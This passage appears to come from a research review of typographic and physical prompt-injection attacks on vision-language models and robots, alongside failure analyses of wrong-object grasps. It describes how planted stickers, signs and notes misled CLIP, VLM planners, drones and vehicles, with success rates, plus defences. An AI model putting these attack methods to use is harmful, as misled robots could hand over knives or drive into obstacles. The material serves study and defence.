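| LLaVA 1.6 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

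The LLaVA models use the OpenAI encoder that scored 33.9% alone, but the 34B version scored 84.9%. The encoder must therefore still supply plenty of information about the object, and the language model affects whether the answer is based on that information or on the writing. A larger language model generally helped, though Llama 3.2 Vision did worse than much smaller models. Telling the models not to be fooled by typographic attacks made little difference. A retrained LLaVA also did no better on these photographs with an encoder that had resisted text better when tested alone.

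The closed models in this comparison date from 2025 or earlier. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tests newer open models on RIO-Bench, a set of questions about pictures with misleading writing. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 70.1% correctly and InternVL3.5-14B 53.1%. The wrong answers include ordinary mistakes as well as those caused by the text. Neither comparison includes a flagship model from 2026, so it is uncertain how likely one would be to mistake the jar for a mug.

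Recent models can also miss clearly visible text. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026) reports that VLMs read only one of two legible layers of text. A robot's VLM may therefore miss some of the text in a scene, even if it reads single labels well.

Planted text can blend into a scene. Iranmanesh and Liu describe SceneTAP, a system that uses a language model to plan misleading text that suits its surroundings. The text misled VLMs in both physical scenes and edited images. A filter that checks only for out-of-place text would probably miss a misleading label that looks natural on a jar.

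### What makes a written instruction work

Ling and colleagues tested written instructions as an attack on ten VLMs, in simulated and real scenes. The tasks included answering questions, planning and navigation, which differ from choosing an object to grasp. The attack did not depend on knowing what the user had asked, and its highest success rate was 98%.

Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, studied when a model obeys text in an image. They turned 1,000 harmful requests into pictures of text and told four VLMs to follow the instructions in the image. A separate model then converted each picture and the original text into vectors of length 1, and the researchers measured the distance between them. For vectors of this length, the distance is another way of expressing CLIP's cosine score:

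$$d = \sqrt{2-2s}$$

A smaller distance between the picture's vector and the text's vector means a higher cosine similarity. With one of the two embedding models tested, the average distance fell from 1.265 for letters 6 pixels high to 1.090 for letters 28 pixels high, which corresponds to the cosine rising from about 0.20 to 0.41. Across twelve font sizes, the VLMs followed the text more often when the distance was smaller, with correlations between distance and success ranging from -0.71 to -0.93, depending on the models.

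The relationship may mostly reflect whether the model can read the letters. Mistral-Large-3 obeyed 15.0% of requests at a font size of 6 pixels and 73.5% at 10, but the rate barely rose after that, reaching 74.5% at 28, even though the distance kept falling. Not every model obeys legible text. Across the twelve font sizes, GPT-4o obeyed at most 7.7% of the requests in pictures, compared with 35.6% when it received them as ordinary text.

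The experiment provides little direct evidence about household robots. The user told the models to follow the picture, whereas someone who asks for a mug hasn't told the robot to obey notes on the table. The experiment also tested whether the models would answer harmful requests, and a note reading "take this one" contains nothing that a safety filter would obviously block.

### Innocent labels and necessary ones

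Many household objects carry writing that doesn't describe them or their contents. An old jam jar may hold screws, and a shoe box may hold cables. A mug may carry the name of a coffee brand, so a robot asked for the coffee could bring the mug instead of the packet. Such writing can affect the robot's choice in the same way as text planted to deceive it.

In many other cases, the writing is the best evidence available. If two white medicine bottles differ only in their printed names, a robot that ignored text would choose the wrong bottle half the time, and that mistake could be far more serious than bringing a sugar jar. Writing can also distinguish look-alike mugs if one has its owner's name on it.

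How much a robot should rely on printed text depends on the request. A mug's form and use are usually visible, so a paper label should count for little when the user asks for a mug. If the user asks for ibuprofen, the label is almost the only evidence of what a closed bottle contains. A jar's label would also be useful if it read "SUGAR" and the user had asked for sugar.

*Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings* describes an encoder that can follow instructions to represent either an object or the word written on it. In tests with pictures of objects labeled with the name of another category, telling the encoder to ignore the text made it more resistant to the misleading labels. A robot would still have to decide which instruction to give, and even a sensible choice can fail. For example, a robot asked for jam has good reason to read labels, but it could then pick a reused jam jar that contains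 screws.

### Two defences for CLIP and what they cost

Defense-Prefix, which Azuma and Matsui introduced in 2023, changes the text vector $t$ by placing a learned token before each object name, such as "mug". It leaves CLIP's own parameters unchanged. Dyslexify changes the image vector $v$ by preventing the selected attention heads from adding information to the class token.

Liu and colleagues compared both with their own method, which identifies the relevant heads differently. The table gives average accuracy for five CLIP models on three sets of photographs with misleading sticky notes. The Dyslexify row uses results from Hufe and colleagues, who selected the heads with a larger set of pictures.

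| | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 55.1% | 51.3% | 54.8% |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Dyslexify | 68.5% | 70.7% | 72.2% |
| Liu and colleagues' method | 71.7% | 78.7% | 74.7% |

All three defences kept accuracy at about 81% on a standard set of ordinary pictures, close to the level without a defence. But with Dyslexify, the models still misclassified 28 to 32% of the objects next to misleading notes, though some of those mistakes would have happened without the notes. Liu and colleagues also measured how often a model answered with the written word. With their method, models still did this 13 to 23% of the time on RTA-100, down from 31 to 46%.

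Results also differ widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. With one CLIP model, Hufe and colleagues found that Defense-Prefix scored 82.8% on Disentangling and Dyslexify scored 60.6%, but Dyslexify did better on the other two datasets.

Dyslexify reduces a model's ability to read. When Hufe and colleagues asked the altered models to match pictures of words to lists of possible answers, accuracy fell by 8 to 30 percentage points. One model's accuracy dropped from 65.8% to 35.5% with the shorter list. Hufe and colleagues advise against using the altered models where text recognition is useful, which would rule them out for choosing between the medicine bottles. Defense-Prefix leaves the image vector unchanged, so a system could in principle omit the prefix when it needs to read text.

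A simpler method, which detects text and blurs it before CLIP receives the picture, did better than Dyslexify on the researchers' own set of pictures with added text. For one of the larger models, accuracy was 79.6% with blurring and 68.8% with Dyslexify. Blurring adds work for every picture, but the robot can keep the original in case it needs to read the label.

Neither defence transfers easily to the VLMs in newer robots. Defense-Prefix changes the object names that CLIP compares with an image, but a VLM that writes its own answer makes no such comparison. Dyslexify protects only the class token, but many VLMs use the patches directly, so the text can still reach them. Liu and colleagues adapted their method by switching off the selected heads for all patches. Across seven VLMs, average accuracy on RIO-Bench rose by at most 1.7 percentage points, and for InternVL3.5-14B it barely changed.

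## From misread text to the wrong object picked up

When CLIP mistakes a jar labelled "MUG" for a mug, several other programs have to act on the mistake before a gripper closes on the jar. In May 2026, Iranmanesh and Liu followed such mistakes through a complete household robot in simulation by putting a sticker with the requested object's name in the robot's path.

### From a sticker to a target on the map

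In this robot, DETIC detects and outlines the objects, and CLIP can relabel the best match as the requested object if it scores above 0.28. This changes only the label, not the outline or the depth readings, so the robot still has the correct position for a mislabelled object.

The robot then enters the label in its semantic map, a stored 3D record of which object is where. This map divides the room into 5-centimetre cubes. On the invented table, the sugar jar is 0.50 metres to the camera's right and 0.70 metres in front of it. If the map used the same axes, dividing each distance by 0.05 metres would put the jar in column 10, row 14. Once CLIP has misread the jar's label, the map records a mug there.

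The robot's planner looks up the target's position in the map and never checks the label against a new image. The map has the wrong label for the jar but the correct position, so the robot can follow an accurate route to the wrong object.

### Why no threshold keeps the sticker out

The threshold has to be low enough to accept the requested object and high enough to reject everything else. Without stickers this was possible, because the scores of requested objects and other objects didn't overlap. Iranmanesh and Liu describe 0.28 as the only workable value, but by their own figures 0.26 would separate the two groups just as well.

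A sticker naming the goal is different because, according to Iranmanesh and Liu, it scores in the same range as the goal itself.

| Threshold | True goals (0.28–0.30) | Other objects (0.17–0.25) | Stickers naming the goal (0.28–0.30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | all pass | some pass | all pass |
| 0.26 | all pass | none pass | all pass |
| 0.29 | some pass | none pass | some pass |
| 0.30 | none pass | none pass | none pass |

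To accept every true goal and reject every sticker, the threshold $\theta$ would have to satisfy

$$\theta < 0.28 \quad \text{and} \quad \theta \geq 0.30$$

and no number does.

Iranmanesh and Liu expect a picture of the word "cup" and a picture of a cup to get similar scores because CLIP compares both with the same words. The scores could still differ, but a sticker that scored higher than the cup would also pass, because the threshold rejects only low scores.

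Choosing the highest score wouldn't reliably solve the problem either. The two ranges overlap, and Iranmanesh and Liu placed each sticker closer to the robot's starting point than the real object, so the robot could usually label the sticker before it had seen a better match.

### Forty wrong items in 59 episodes

HomeRobot's validation set contains 1,199 episodes, each with its own combination of home, requested object and starting position. Iranmanesh and Liu first ran the robot without stickers and kept only the episodes in which it finished the task or failed at the last step, so that they could attribute any wrong pick to the sticker.

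| Result without a sticker | Episodes | Wrong item picked up with a sticker |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to find the object | 860 | left out |
| Failed to pick it up | 159 | left out |
| Failed to reach the destination | 121 | left out |
| Failed only to put the object down | 49 | 33 |
| Completed the task | 10 | 7 |

With a sticker in the scene, the robot picked up the wrong item in 40 of the 59 eligible episodes (67.8%). If those episodes were a random sample from a larger set, the rate in that set could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 78%.

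In 37 of the 40 episodes, the robot picked up the sticker. In the other three, it picked up a knife that partly hid the sticker. DETIC's crop around the knife also included some of the sticker's text. CLIP scored the whole crop, and the robot recorded the knife as the requested object.

Most of the successful attacks made the robot mistake a written word for the object it names, and only three made it mistake one household object for another. The standard set-up put the sticker on a flat surface such as a table, chair or floor, so the experiment provides little evidence about a word stuck to an object such as the sugar jar. The knife cases are the closest to this situation because the crop contained both an object and a misleading word.

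In seven of the 40 episodes, the robot also put the wrong item down at the destination. In the other 33, it carried the item there but failed to put it down, as it had before with the right object. The sticker made no visible difference in the remaining 19 episodes. Iranmanesh and Liu conclude that the viewing angle, something in the way or a poor crop kept the sticker's score at or below 0.28 in those episodes.

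### A wrong label that stays in the map

This robot has no step for noticing that it misread a label at a glance, as a person often does on getting closer. In several episodes it labelled the sticker early, explored the room for several seconds and then came back to pick the sticker up, using the position and label in its map.

In all 40 successful attacks, the robot reached for a position stored in its map. Iranmanesh and Liu note that the sticker was visible at the time of the pick, so the robot acted on an old label when a new image was available. Checking that image with the same CLIP model might have repeated the mistake. The map's design would also allow the robot to reach for something it could no longer see, but the experiment doesn't show this.

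A permanent label also gives a misreading more chances to do harm. Suppose CLIP has a probability $p$ of misreading the jar in any one image. If a single misreading is enough to fix the label, the probability that the map is wrong after $n$ images is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If CLIP has a 5% chance of mislabeling the jar in each image, the chance of at least one error reaches 64% after 20 images. The real figure would probably be lower, since images taken moments apart look alike and CLIP tends to get them all right or all wrong. Still, a robot that looks at the jar more often could become more likely to mislabel it, even though extra looks should help.

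Other simulations show how a planner acts on a false description of its surroundings. In *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (2026), attackers altered the written description that a language-model planner received. A robot told to pick up bread went for a tomato, and another told to move one block moved a different one. The plans were coherent and the robots completed them, so their movements would not have revealed the error. No camera read the false text in these attacks, so they don't show how often a printed label would reach the planner. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) also adds a sign's words directly to the planner's observations, so it describes its success rates as an upper bound.

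### A simulated robot with an added weakness

Iranmanesh and Liu added the vulnerable part, CLIP, themselves, and they state that the original detector, DETIC, is not susceptible to misleading text. They also report that text misled EmbCLIP, an existing CLIP-based agent that navigates to objects but doesn't pick them up. This supports their choice of CLIP, but they don't report how often the text misled EmbCLIP.

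The simulator simplifies grasping, and a real gripper might well fail to lift a sticker lying flat on a table. That would turn many of the 37 sticker picks into failed grasps of the wrong item. The knives would be easier to pick up and more dangerous to hand to someone.

The robot also performed poorly before anyone interfered, fully succeeding in only 10 of 1,199 episodes. It couldn't finish most of the 59 eligible episodes. Keeping only those 59 was a sensible way to isolate the sticker's effect, but a more capable robot might see and label things differently.

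Iranmanesh and Liu call the viewing conditions uncontrolled because they couldn't choose the exact angle from which the robot would see each sticker. But they did place the stickers in unobstructed positions within the camera's view and turn them towards the robot's expected approach. A stray label on a shelf would usually be harder to read. The 67.8% is best understood as the result of showing well-placed stickers to a robot with a known weakness.

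### Wrong cars, wrong roofs and wrong commands

Text has also misled drones and ground vehicles, but often by changing what the machine did rather than which object it chose. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used an automated search to choose the wording and appearance of misleading signs. They tested the signs on four systems, each with GPT-4o and with InternVL2.5 8B, a small open model. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

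| Task | What the sign changed | GPT-4o | InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a police car from a drone (simulated images) | object | 92.0% | 92.5% |
| Choose a safe roof for landing (simulated images) | landing place | 72.8% | 66.4% |
| Drive through traffic (road photographs) | command | 81.8% | 54.7% |
| Drive a small real vehicle, sign on the obstacle | command | 87.8% | 54.3% |
| Drive a small real vehicle, sign beside the obstacle | command | 92.5% | 42.1% |

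The police-car search most resembles a robot looking for a mug. A system called CloudTrack uses a detector to find the cars in view and a VLM to check each one against the description. A civilian car passed as the police car when it carried a sign with misleading text. On images that weren't used to design the sign, this still happened 91.0% of the time with GPT-4o and 66.5% with InternVL.

In Burbano and colleagues' example, the real police car had no markings, and GPT-4o had rejected both cars before the attack. The false text supplied the missing evidence. A robot looking for ibuprofen among unlabelled bottles could make the same mistake if one of them were falsely labelled ibuprofen, because it would have good reason to rely on the only label.

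The landing test also involved a choice between two roofs in view, one empty and one dangerous. With the sign present, the drone chose the dangerous roof and landed on it in 92% of flight simulator runs. Without the sign, it always landed on the empty roof.

The errors in the driving tests were wrong commands. In the real-vehicle test, a second vehicle blocked the way and the correct command was to stop. GPT-4o recognised the obstacle and mentioned the risk of a collision, but followed the sign and issued the command to proceed. Without a sign, it issued that command only 4.3% of the time. Because the model had recognised the obstacle correctly, asking it to identify the objects in front of it wouldn't have caught the error.

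In their January 2026 study of physical prompt injection, Ling and colleagues also measured commands and answers. They counted an attack as successful if the model's reply contained a word chosen by the attacker. On a real ground vehicle, where the model had to choose from a short list of moves such as turning or stopping, attacks succeeded 80 to 98% of the time, depending on the model. Some of their indoor tests used Habitat, the simulator HomeRobot runs on, but none involved picking anything up.

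Their results show that the attack's success depends heavily on whether the camera can read the text. With GPT-4o, the attack succeeded 93% of the time when the text was one metre from the vehicle and 36% when it was five metres away. At a viewing angle of 60 degrees, the rate fell to 12%. A household robot works mostly within a metre or two of the objects it handles, so distance alone would rarely protect it.

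Scene text can also delay a robot without changing its choice. In *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, Han, Wu and Chen (2026) found text that made models reason at great length about road scenes. The longest delay was 6.96 times the normal response time, and 4.74 times when they printed the text and placed it in a real scene.

### Notes on a real robot's table

The closest test with a real arm came in August 2026. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) put printed notes on a robot arm's worktable, among plastic fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets. They photographed the scene from above, gave a VLM the photo and a command such as putting a banana in the blue basket, and recorded which object and basket it chose, without moving the arm.

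Across 20 notes, the attacker got the intended result in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. A harmless note wishing the reader a nice day never produced such a result. Most of the notes concerned the basket, so a typical successful attack would have put the right object in the wrong place.

One note told the robot to take a carrot instead. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the carrot in every trial under two of the three commands, including the one that asked for a banana. GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL never chose it. Gemini's 100% rate comes from 60 trials, but these were ten repetitions of each of six combinations of photograph and command, with the model's randomness set to the minimum. The result shows that the substitution can happen consistently in a few scenes, but it is weak evidence of how common it would be in others.

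If the arm had carried out that plan, it would have picked up the wrong object, but for a different reason than the robot that mistook a knife for the requested object. Gemini identified the carrot correctly but followed the note. In 99.9% of successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note. Comparing the object in the plan with the one in the command would therefore catch the carrot error.

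Notes that looked like ordinary labels for the baskets never worked on any of the three models, which is reassuring about innocent signs. But these labels described where things should go. Samarakoon and colleagues didn't put a false name on an object, so their result doesn't show whether a VLM would mistake the sugar jar for a mug if it were labeled as one.

Other tests of robot planners have also used wrong commands. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes misleading text with commands for a robot to drop what it is holding, or to throw a credit card in the bin instead of putting it on a shelf. In the second case, the robot would still be holding the right card. GPT-5 could read the added text but often left it out of its plans, so a newer model that reads text well may not always follow it.

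### The missing measurement

A search of research papers from 2026 found no experiment that measured how often scene text makes a real robot arm grasp the wrong object. It also found none that measured this for VLAs, on either real or simulated arms. The search was not exhaustive, so such an experiment may exist.

The usual robustness tests don't cover misleading text. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), for example, tests VLAs under seven other kinds of change: the camera, the robot, the instruction's wording, the lighting, the background, image noise and the layout of objects. The attacks on VLAs that Iranmanesh and Liu review use specially designed image patches and surface textures, which interfere with a model differently from readable words.

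A VLA's response to the sugar jar is hard to predict. Its image encoder may respond strongly to the label, but its training on robot movements may have taught it to reach for things shaped like mugs. It might also ignore both label and shape and go where the mug usually stood in training. Experimenters could separate these possibilities by repeating the request with the jar unlabelled, with a blank label, with an unrelated word and with "MUG". They would move the objects between trials and record which one the gripper closes on.

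## How often a wrong choice of object is the cause of failure

When a robot fails to bring the mug nearest the kettle, its model may have chosen the wrong mug, the policy controlling the arm may not have followed the instruction, or the gripper may have dropped the right mug. A success rate doesn't separate these causes, so researchers need other measurements to determine how often each one leads to failure.

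### Telling the causes apart

If a VLM outputs a point before the arm moves, an experimenter can compare the point with the arm's path to see which step failed. When the robot is asked for mug B, a point on mug A means that the VLM chose the wrong mug. If the point is on B but the arm goes to A, the movement policy did not follow the point. If the arm goes to B but the gripper closes just beside it, the grasp failed.

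A VLA doesn't output such a point, so experimenters have to change the scene or the instruction and watch the arm. If they replace "mug" with "kettle" and the arm makes the same movement, the policy isn't using the name. If they move the mug and the arm still goes to where the mug was, the policy has learned a location instead of an object. If they clear everything else off the table, any remaining failures can't come from choosing the wrong object.

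Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, used random choice as a comparison. In one of their simulated household tasks, a ball lies on a surface, two upside-down mugs drop, and one of them covers the ball. The robot then has to lift that mug. A grasping program that went for a mug at random succeeded in 17.3% of trials. When Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 pointed out the mug first, the same program succeeded in 28.2%. If $q$ is the chance of choosing the right mug and $g$ the chance of lifting whichever mug the robot chose, then

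$$\text{success} = q \times g$$

With random choice, $q$ is one half, so $g$ is about 0.35, and the VLM's $q$ is 0.282 divided by 0.346, or about 0.82. On these figures, the VLM chose the wrong mug in nearly one trial in five, and the gripper failed to lift the chosen mug, right or wrong, about two times in three. The estimate assumes that both versions of the robot were equally good at lifting mugs.

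### Success, grasp-anything and reach

In February 2026, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, a study from Naver Labs Europe, tested VLAs on a task with very little to it besides the choice of object. A simulated arm faces an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug and a large marker pen, and receives an instruction such as "grasp the mug". The movement is the same for every instruction. They scored each episode in three ways:

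- **Success:** the gripper is holding the named object at the end.
- **Grasp-anything:** the gripper grasped at least one object at some point, whether or not it was the named one.
- **Reach:** the gripper finished within 5 centimetres of the named object.

Subtracting successful episodes from grasp-anything episodes gives an upper limit on how many failed episodes involved grasping a wrong object. The actual number may be lower, because the difference also includes episodes in which the arm grasped the right object but dropped it.

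The objects' positions varied more in each successive setting. In the first, each object stayed within its own 4 by 6 centimetre patch, about as much variation as in LIBERO, the set of simulated robot tasks described earlier. The patches then grew to 8 by 12 and 12 by 16 centimetres. In the last, an object could be anywhere in a 35 by 50 centimetre area. Emukpere and colleagues trained the policies separately for each setting, using demonstrations from a program that knew the exact positions, and reported the best configuration's results over 100 test episodes.

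| | Success | Grasp-anything | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, small patches | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| SmolVLA, medium patches | 37% | 48% | 93% |
| SmolVLA, large patches | 41% | 50% | 100% |
| SmolVLA, anywhere | 2% | 12% | 4% |
| π0.5, large patches | 10% | 11% | 60% |
| π0.5, anywhere | 6% | 15% | 16% |

SmolVLA has 450 million parameters, while π0.5 has more than 3 billion. With only 100 episodes per row, the difference between 37% and 41% means little.

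The other columns suggest that the steep fall from 90% to 37% came mostly from missed grasps, not from a failure to understand the instruction. With medium patches, the gripper finished near the right object in 93 episodes and grasped nothing in 52. At most 11 episodes could have failed with a wrong object in the gripper. π0.5 had the same trouble with large patches, where it succeeded in 10 of the 11 episodes in which it grasped anything. Its scores may understate what it can do, because Emukpere and colleagues kept its vision encoder fixed and trained only the part that produces movements.

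### Going where the object usually was

A second experiment used the small patches again but changed which objects appeared in them. During training, each object appeared in three of the five patches. In the test, it appeared in one of the other two. SmolVLA had therefore seen every object and every patch, but not these pairings.

| SmolVLA | Success | Grasp-anything | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar pairings | 44% | 57% | 100% |
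| Unfamiliar pairings | 0% | 31% | 2% |

The gripper still grasped something in 31 of the 100 episodes with unfamiliar pairings. It almost never finished near the named object, so nearly all of those grasps were probably of other objects. This is the study's clearest sign of wrong-referent errors.

A policy can learn this habit because it is trained only to reproduce the demonstrated movements. If the mug always stands at the left end of the table in the demonstrations, moving left on the word "mug" works as well as recognising a mug. Both produce the same movements in the training data, and they differ only once somebody moves the mug. If an apple then stands at the left end, the arm picks up the apple with a good grasp.

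SmolVLA hadn't simply memorised one place for each word, though. With three familiar patches per object, an arm that chose among them at random would have reached the named object about a third of the time, and SmolVLA did so every time. It must have used the camera images, either to find the object among its three usual places or to recognise the whole arrangement. The large patches in the earlier experiment point the same way. If objects are equally likely to be anywhere in a patch, an arm that always goes to the centre finishes within 5 centimetres of the object in only

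$$\frac{\pi \times 5^2}{12 \times 16} \approx 41\%$$

of episodes, whereas SmolVLA managed 100%. The habit seems to restrict where the policy will go for a given object, while vision still guides the arm within those places.

In the small patches, by contrast, no point is more than 3.6 centimetres from the centre, so an arm could get a perfect reach score there without detecting the object. A high score on a benchmark with equally tight placement is therefore weak evidence that a VLA has connected the word "mug" with mugs.

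### Does the grasping skill survive?

With objects placed anywhere, SmolVLA grasped something in only 12 of 100 episodes. Emukpere and colleagues watched the failures and saw smooth, confident movements towards seemingly arbitrary places, which occasionally caught an object by chance. They conclude that the policies keep the skill of grasping but lose the ability to direct it at the named object. For SmolVLA, this overstates the skill that remained, since it still made the movement but rarely grasped anything.

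They also removed objects from the table, still placing the rest anywhere:

| Objects on the table | Success | Grasp-anything | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 24% | 38% |
| 2 | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| 5 | 2% | 12% | 4% |

Emukpere and colleagues say the rise in success to 15% with a single object confirms that choosing the target is the main problem. Choice clearly matters, but SmolVLA still failed 85 times when there was only one object. If a second object had added only the problem of choice, the gripper should still have grasped something in about 24% of episodes, and choosing at random should have given a success rate of 7 or 8%. Instead, it grasped something in 4% of episodes and succeeded in 2%, so the second object also made the policy worse at grasping anything.

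Their conclusion fits the unfamiliar pairings much better, because there the objects stayed in familiar patches and the arm kept more than half of its grasping rate while its success rate fell to zero. When objects could be placed anywhere, the policy had trouble locating objects of any kind. Increasing the demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 didn't solve this. SmolVLA's success rate went from 2% to 1%, and π0.5's went from 4% to 6%.

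### When LIBERO changes

LIBERO-PRO, a 2025 benchmark, tests for the same habit in VLAs that have learned LIBERO. It changes the objects' appearance or positions, the wording of the instruction, or the task itself. In a changed task, the robot must do something different in a familiar scene, such as handle a different target object. *GraSLA* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares scores for many models, most of them from other papers.

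| | Ordinary LIBERO | Changed objects | Reworded instruction | Changed positions | Changed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 93.0% | 97.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 96.0% | 95.8% | 20.8% | 0.8% |
| X-VLA | 98.1% | 79.0% | 96.8% | 0.8% | 6.8% |
| SmolVLA | 87.3% | 47.3% | 22.1% | 0.0% | 13.9% |
| GraSLA | 99.3% | 80.6% | 96.2% | 12.7% | 24.0% |

OpenVLA seems to do better after a change than before it, which suggests that the first column comes from different experiments. The gaps among the other columns are far too large for a difference in experiments to explain. Most of the VLAs that Yuan and colleagues list score below 5% when positions change, and none exceeds 24% when the task changes.

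The high scores for reworded instructions are only weak evidence that a policy follows instructions. A policy that ignored the instruction and repeated the movement it had learned for the scene would also score well, because rewording doesn't change the correct movement. That policy would fail if the task changed, because the learned movement would then be wrong.

A score near zero still doesn't show what the gripper picked up. If a policy repeats its old task after the target changes, it handles the wrong object. If it goes to the target's old position, as in an example from Yuan and colleagues, the gripper may close on empty table or on whatever object is there now, and only the second is a wrong pick. Yuan and colleagues' own model, GraSLA, receives 3D measurements and a set of possible grasps, which help somewhat with changed positions. FIT-MAC, which selects the object before the VLA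 acts, has also improved scores on this benchmark.

### Two grounding failures in fifty tasks

Results from a real robot in November 2026 seem to contradict this. In *FEIJOA*, Agarwal, Curtis and colleagues (2026) tested Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, on 50 household and office tasks, and it completed 35. They attribute 13 of the 15 failures to the robot's physical skills and only 2 to grounding or the language model's reasoning. Grounding selected the wrong object in one trial.

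| Manipulation actions needed | Trials | Completed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 16 | 13 | 3 |
| 3–5 | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| All | 50 | 35 | 15 |

In half of the instructions, the robot had to work out what at least one target was, as in "the button with the same color as the smallest chair". Longer tasks failed more often, as one would expect if each grasp, placement or wipe had its own chance of going wrong. With only 50 trials, one wrong object is compatible with a true rate as high as about 11%.

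The system differs from a VLA at almost every step from instruction to movement. Before the tasks began, Agarwal and colleagues scanned the workspace, recording colour images and depth. When an instruction arrives, Gemini 3.8 Flash, a large general-purpose model, decides what to search for. A grounding tool outlines possible matches in the recorded images and gives each one an identifier and a position in the room. The model inspects the candidates, searches again if necessary, and passes the chosen object's identifier to a program for picking, placing, pushing or wiping, so that program doesn't have to interpret a phrase like "the smallest chair" again.

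The model had also never learned to act in that workspace from demonstrations, so it had no learned tendency to go to a particular table for a particular toy. Its errors had other causes. Spot had to drive into position, find a reachable grasp and put things down, which can fail physically in ways that the simulated grasping task doesn't include. The system was also slow, averaging 5.2 minutes per trial, while the demonstrations for SmolVLA lasted 2.5 seconds.

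The count of two also excludes mistakes that the system corrected in time. In a separate test, the grounding tool alone found exactly the right objects for 47.6% of 103 search queries. This rose to 94.2% when the language model inspected the tool's results and searched again. On the robot, 17 of the 35 successes followed a recovery from a failed step or check, although the examples Agarwal and colleagues describe, such as wiping a whiteboard again, are physical ones. Physical failures may also hide some grounding errors, because a robot that gives up after dropping the first toy never has to identify the second.

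### Touching the wrong object in clutter

Guru and colleagues found many more wrong objects when VLAs and related policies had to work in clutter. They surrounded a target with other objects in simulated homes and asked three general-purpose policies, π0.5, MolmoAct2 and DreamZero, to pick it up. The researchers then sorted 611 attempts by outcome:

| Outcome | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Touched no object that could be picked up | 177 | 29% |
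| Touched or grasped the wrong object | 157 | 26% |
| Went for the target but hit another object | 26 | 4% |
| Touched the target but failed to grasp it | 159 | 26% |
| Picked up the target | 92 | 15% |

The 157 attempts are 26% of the total, 30% of the failures and 36% of the attempts in which the gripper touched anything. The category is broad because contact counts even without a proper grasp. Brushing the kettle on the way to the mug counts as a collision instead, but an annotator has to judge from the video where the arm was going.

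Clutter made the wrong choice more likely. Success fell by more than half when at least five objects stood near the target, compared with none. In a subset of scenes that all three policies attempted, almost all of the drop from sparse to cluttered scenes came from approaching or grasping the wrong object. TiPToP, a modular system that uses a VLM, succeeded nearly twice as often as the best policy, but its success rate also fell sharply in clutter.

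The policies also tended to succeed in the same scenes. All three picked up the target in 38 of 1,000 scenes, compared with the 5.5 expected if their successes were independent. Guru and colleagues suspect that the training data is the reason. All three policies had trained on DROID, and in a sample of 396 DROID episodes, only about 17% had four or more objects close to the target. That is plausible, but some scenes are easier than others, which would also make the successes coincide.

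Sorting the videos automatically with Gemini 3.1 would have given a wrong-object rate of 42% instead of 26%. The model recognised 126 of the 157 wrong-object attempts, but also gave that label to 131 other attempts. Even the best VLM that Guru and colleagues tried put only about half of the attempts in the right category, so people need to check a failure rate that comes from a VLM judge.

### Sorting failures by their earliest cause

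Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025), in *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, assigned each failure to the earliest error that led to it. They tested three VLAs and ACT, an imitation policy that takes no instructions, on tasks such as wiping a dish and unzipping a bag with a real two-armed robot. They also ran simpler tests with coloured cubes in simulation. From both sets, they annotated 180 failures:

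| Earliest cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Misaligned approach or grasp | 32% |
| Release too early, too late or in the wrong place | 18% |
| Gradual drift from the intended movement | 15% |
| Not following the instruction | 10% |
| Misjudged position or depth | 9% |
| Timing problems in the policy | 6% |
| Misunderstood language | 6% |

Choosing the wrong object is only part of the 10%. That category also includes wrong spatial relations, steps in the wrong order and confused tasks, such as cleaning a dish when told to put a sponge in a pot. Some of the 6% for misunderstood language may also involve wrong objects, since it covers misread referring expressions. The share of wrong-object errors is therefore probably at most about 16%, the sum of the two categories, unless misjudged positions also sent the arm to a neighbouring object.

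These shares depend heavily on which tasks and failures are included. For example, a robot that has to unzip a bag can't pick the wrong one if there is only one bag on the table. Based on the reported success rates, there were also about 700 failures in the trials under familiar conditions alone, so the 180 annotated cases are a small part of the total.

Assigning a failure to a single category can also hide an interaction between language and movement. In simulation, a VLA called π0 picked up a blue cube about 75% of the time when that was the whole instruction. When it was also told to put the cube on a red one, it picked up the blue cube only around 35% of the time. The extra words evidently disrupted a movement that π0 could otherwise perform, so it is hard to say whether language or grasping caused the failures.

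### Which rates can be compared

Put side by side, the results range from 2% to 31%, but they count different things.

| Experiment | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, familiar objects in unfamiliar places | Failed episodes with any grasp | 31 of 100 episodes |
| Three policies in simulated clutter | Contact with a wrong object | 157 of 611 attempts |
| Three VLAs and ACT on real and simulated tasks | Not following the instruction, including wrong objects | 10% of 180 failures |
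| FEIJOA on Spot | Grounding selected the wrong object | 1 of 50 trials |

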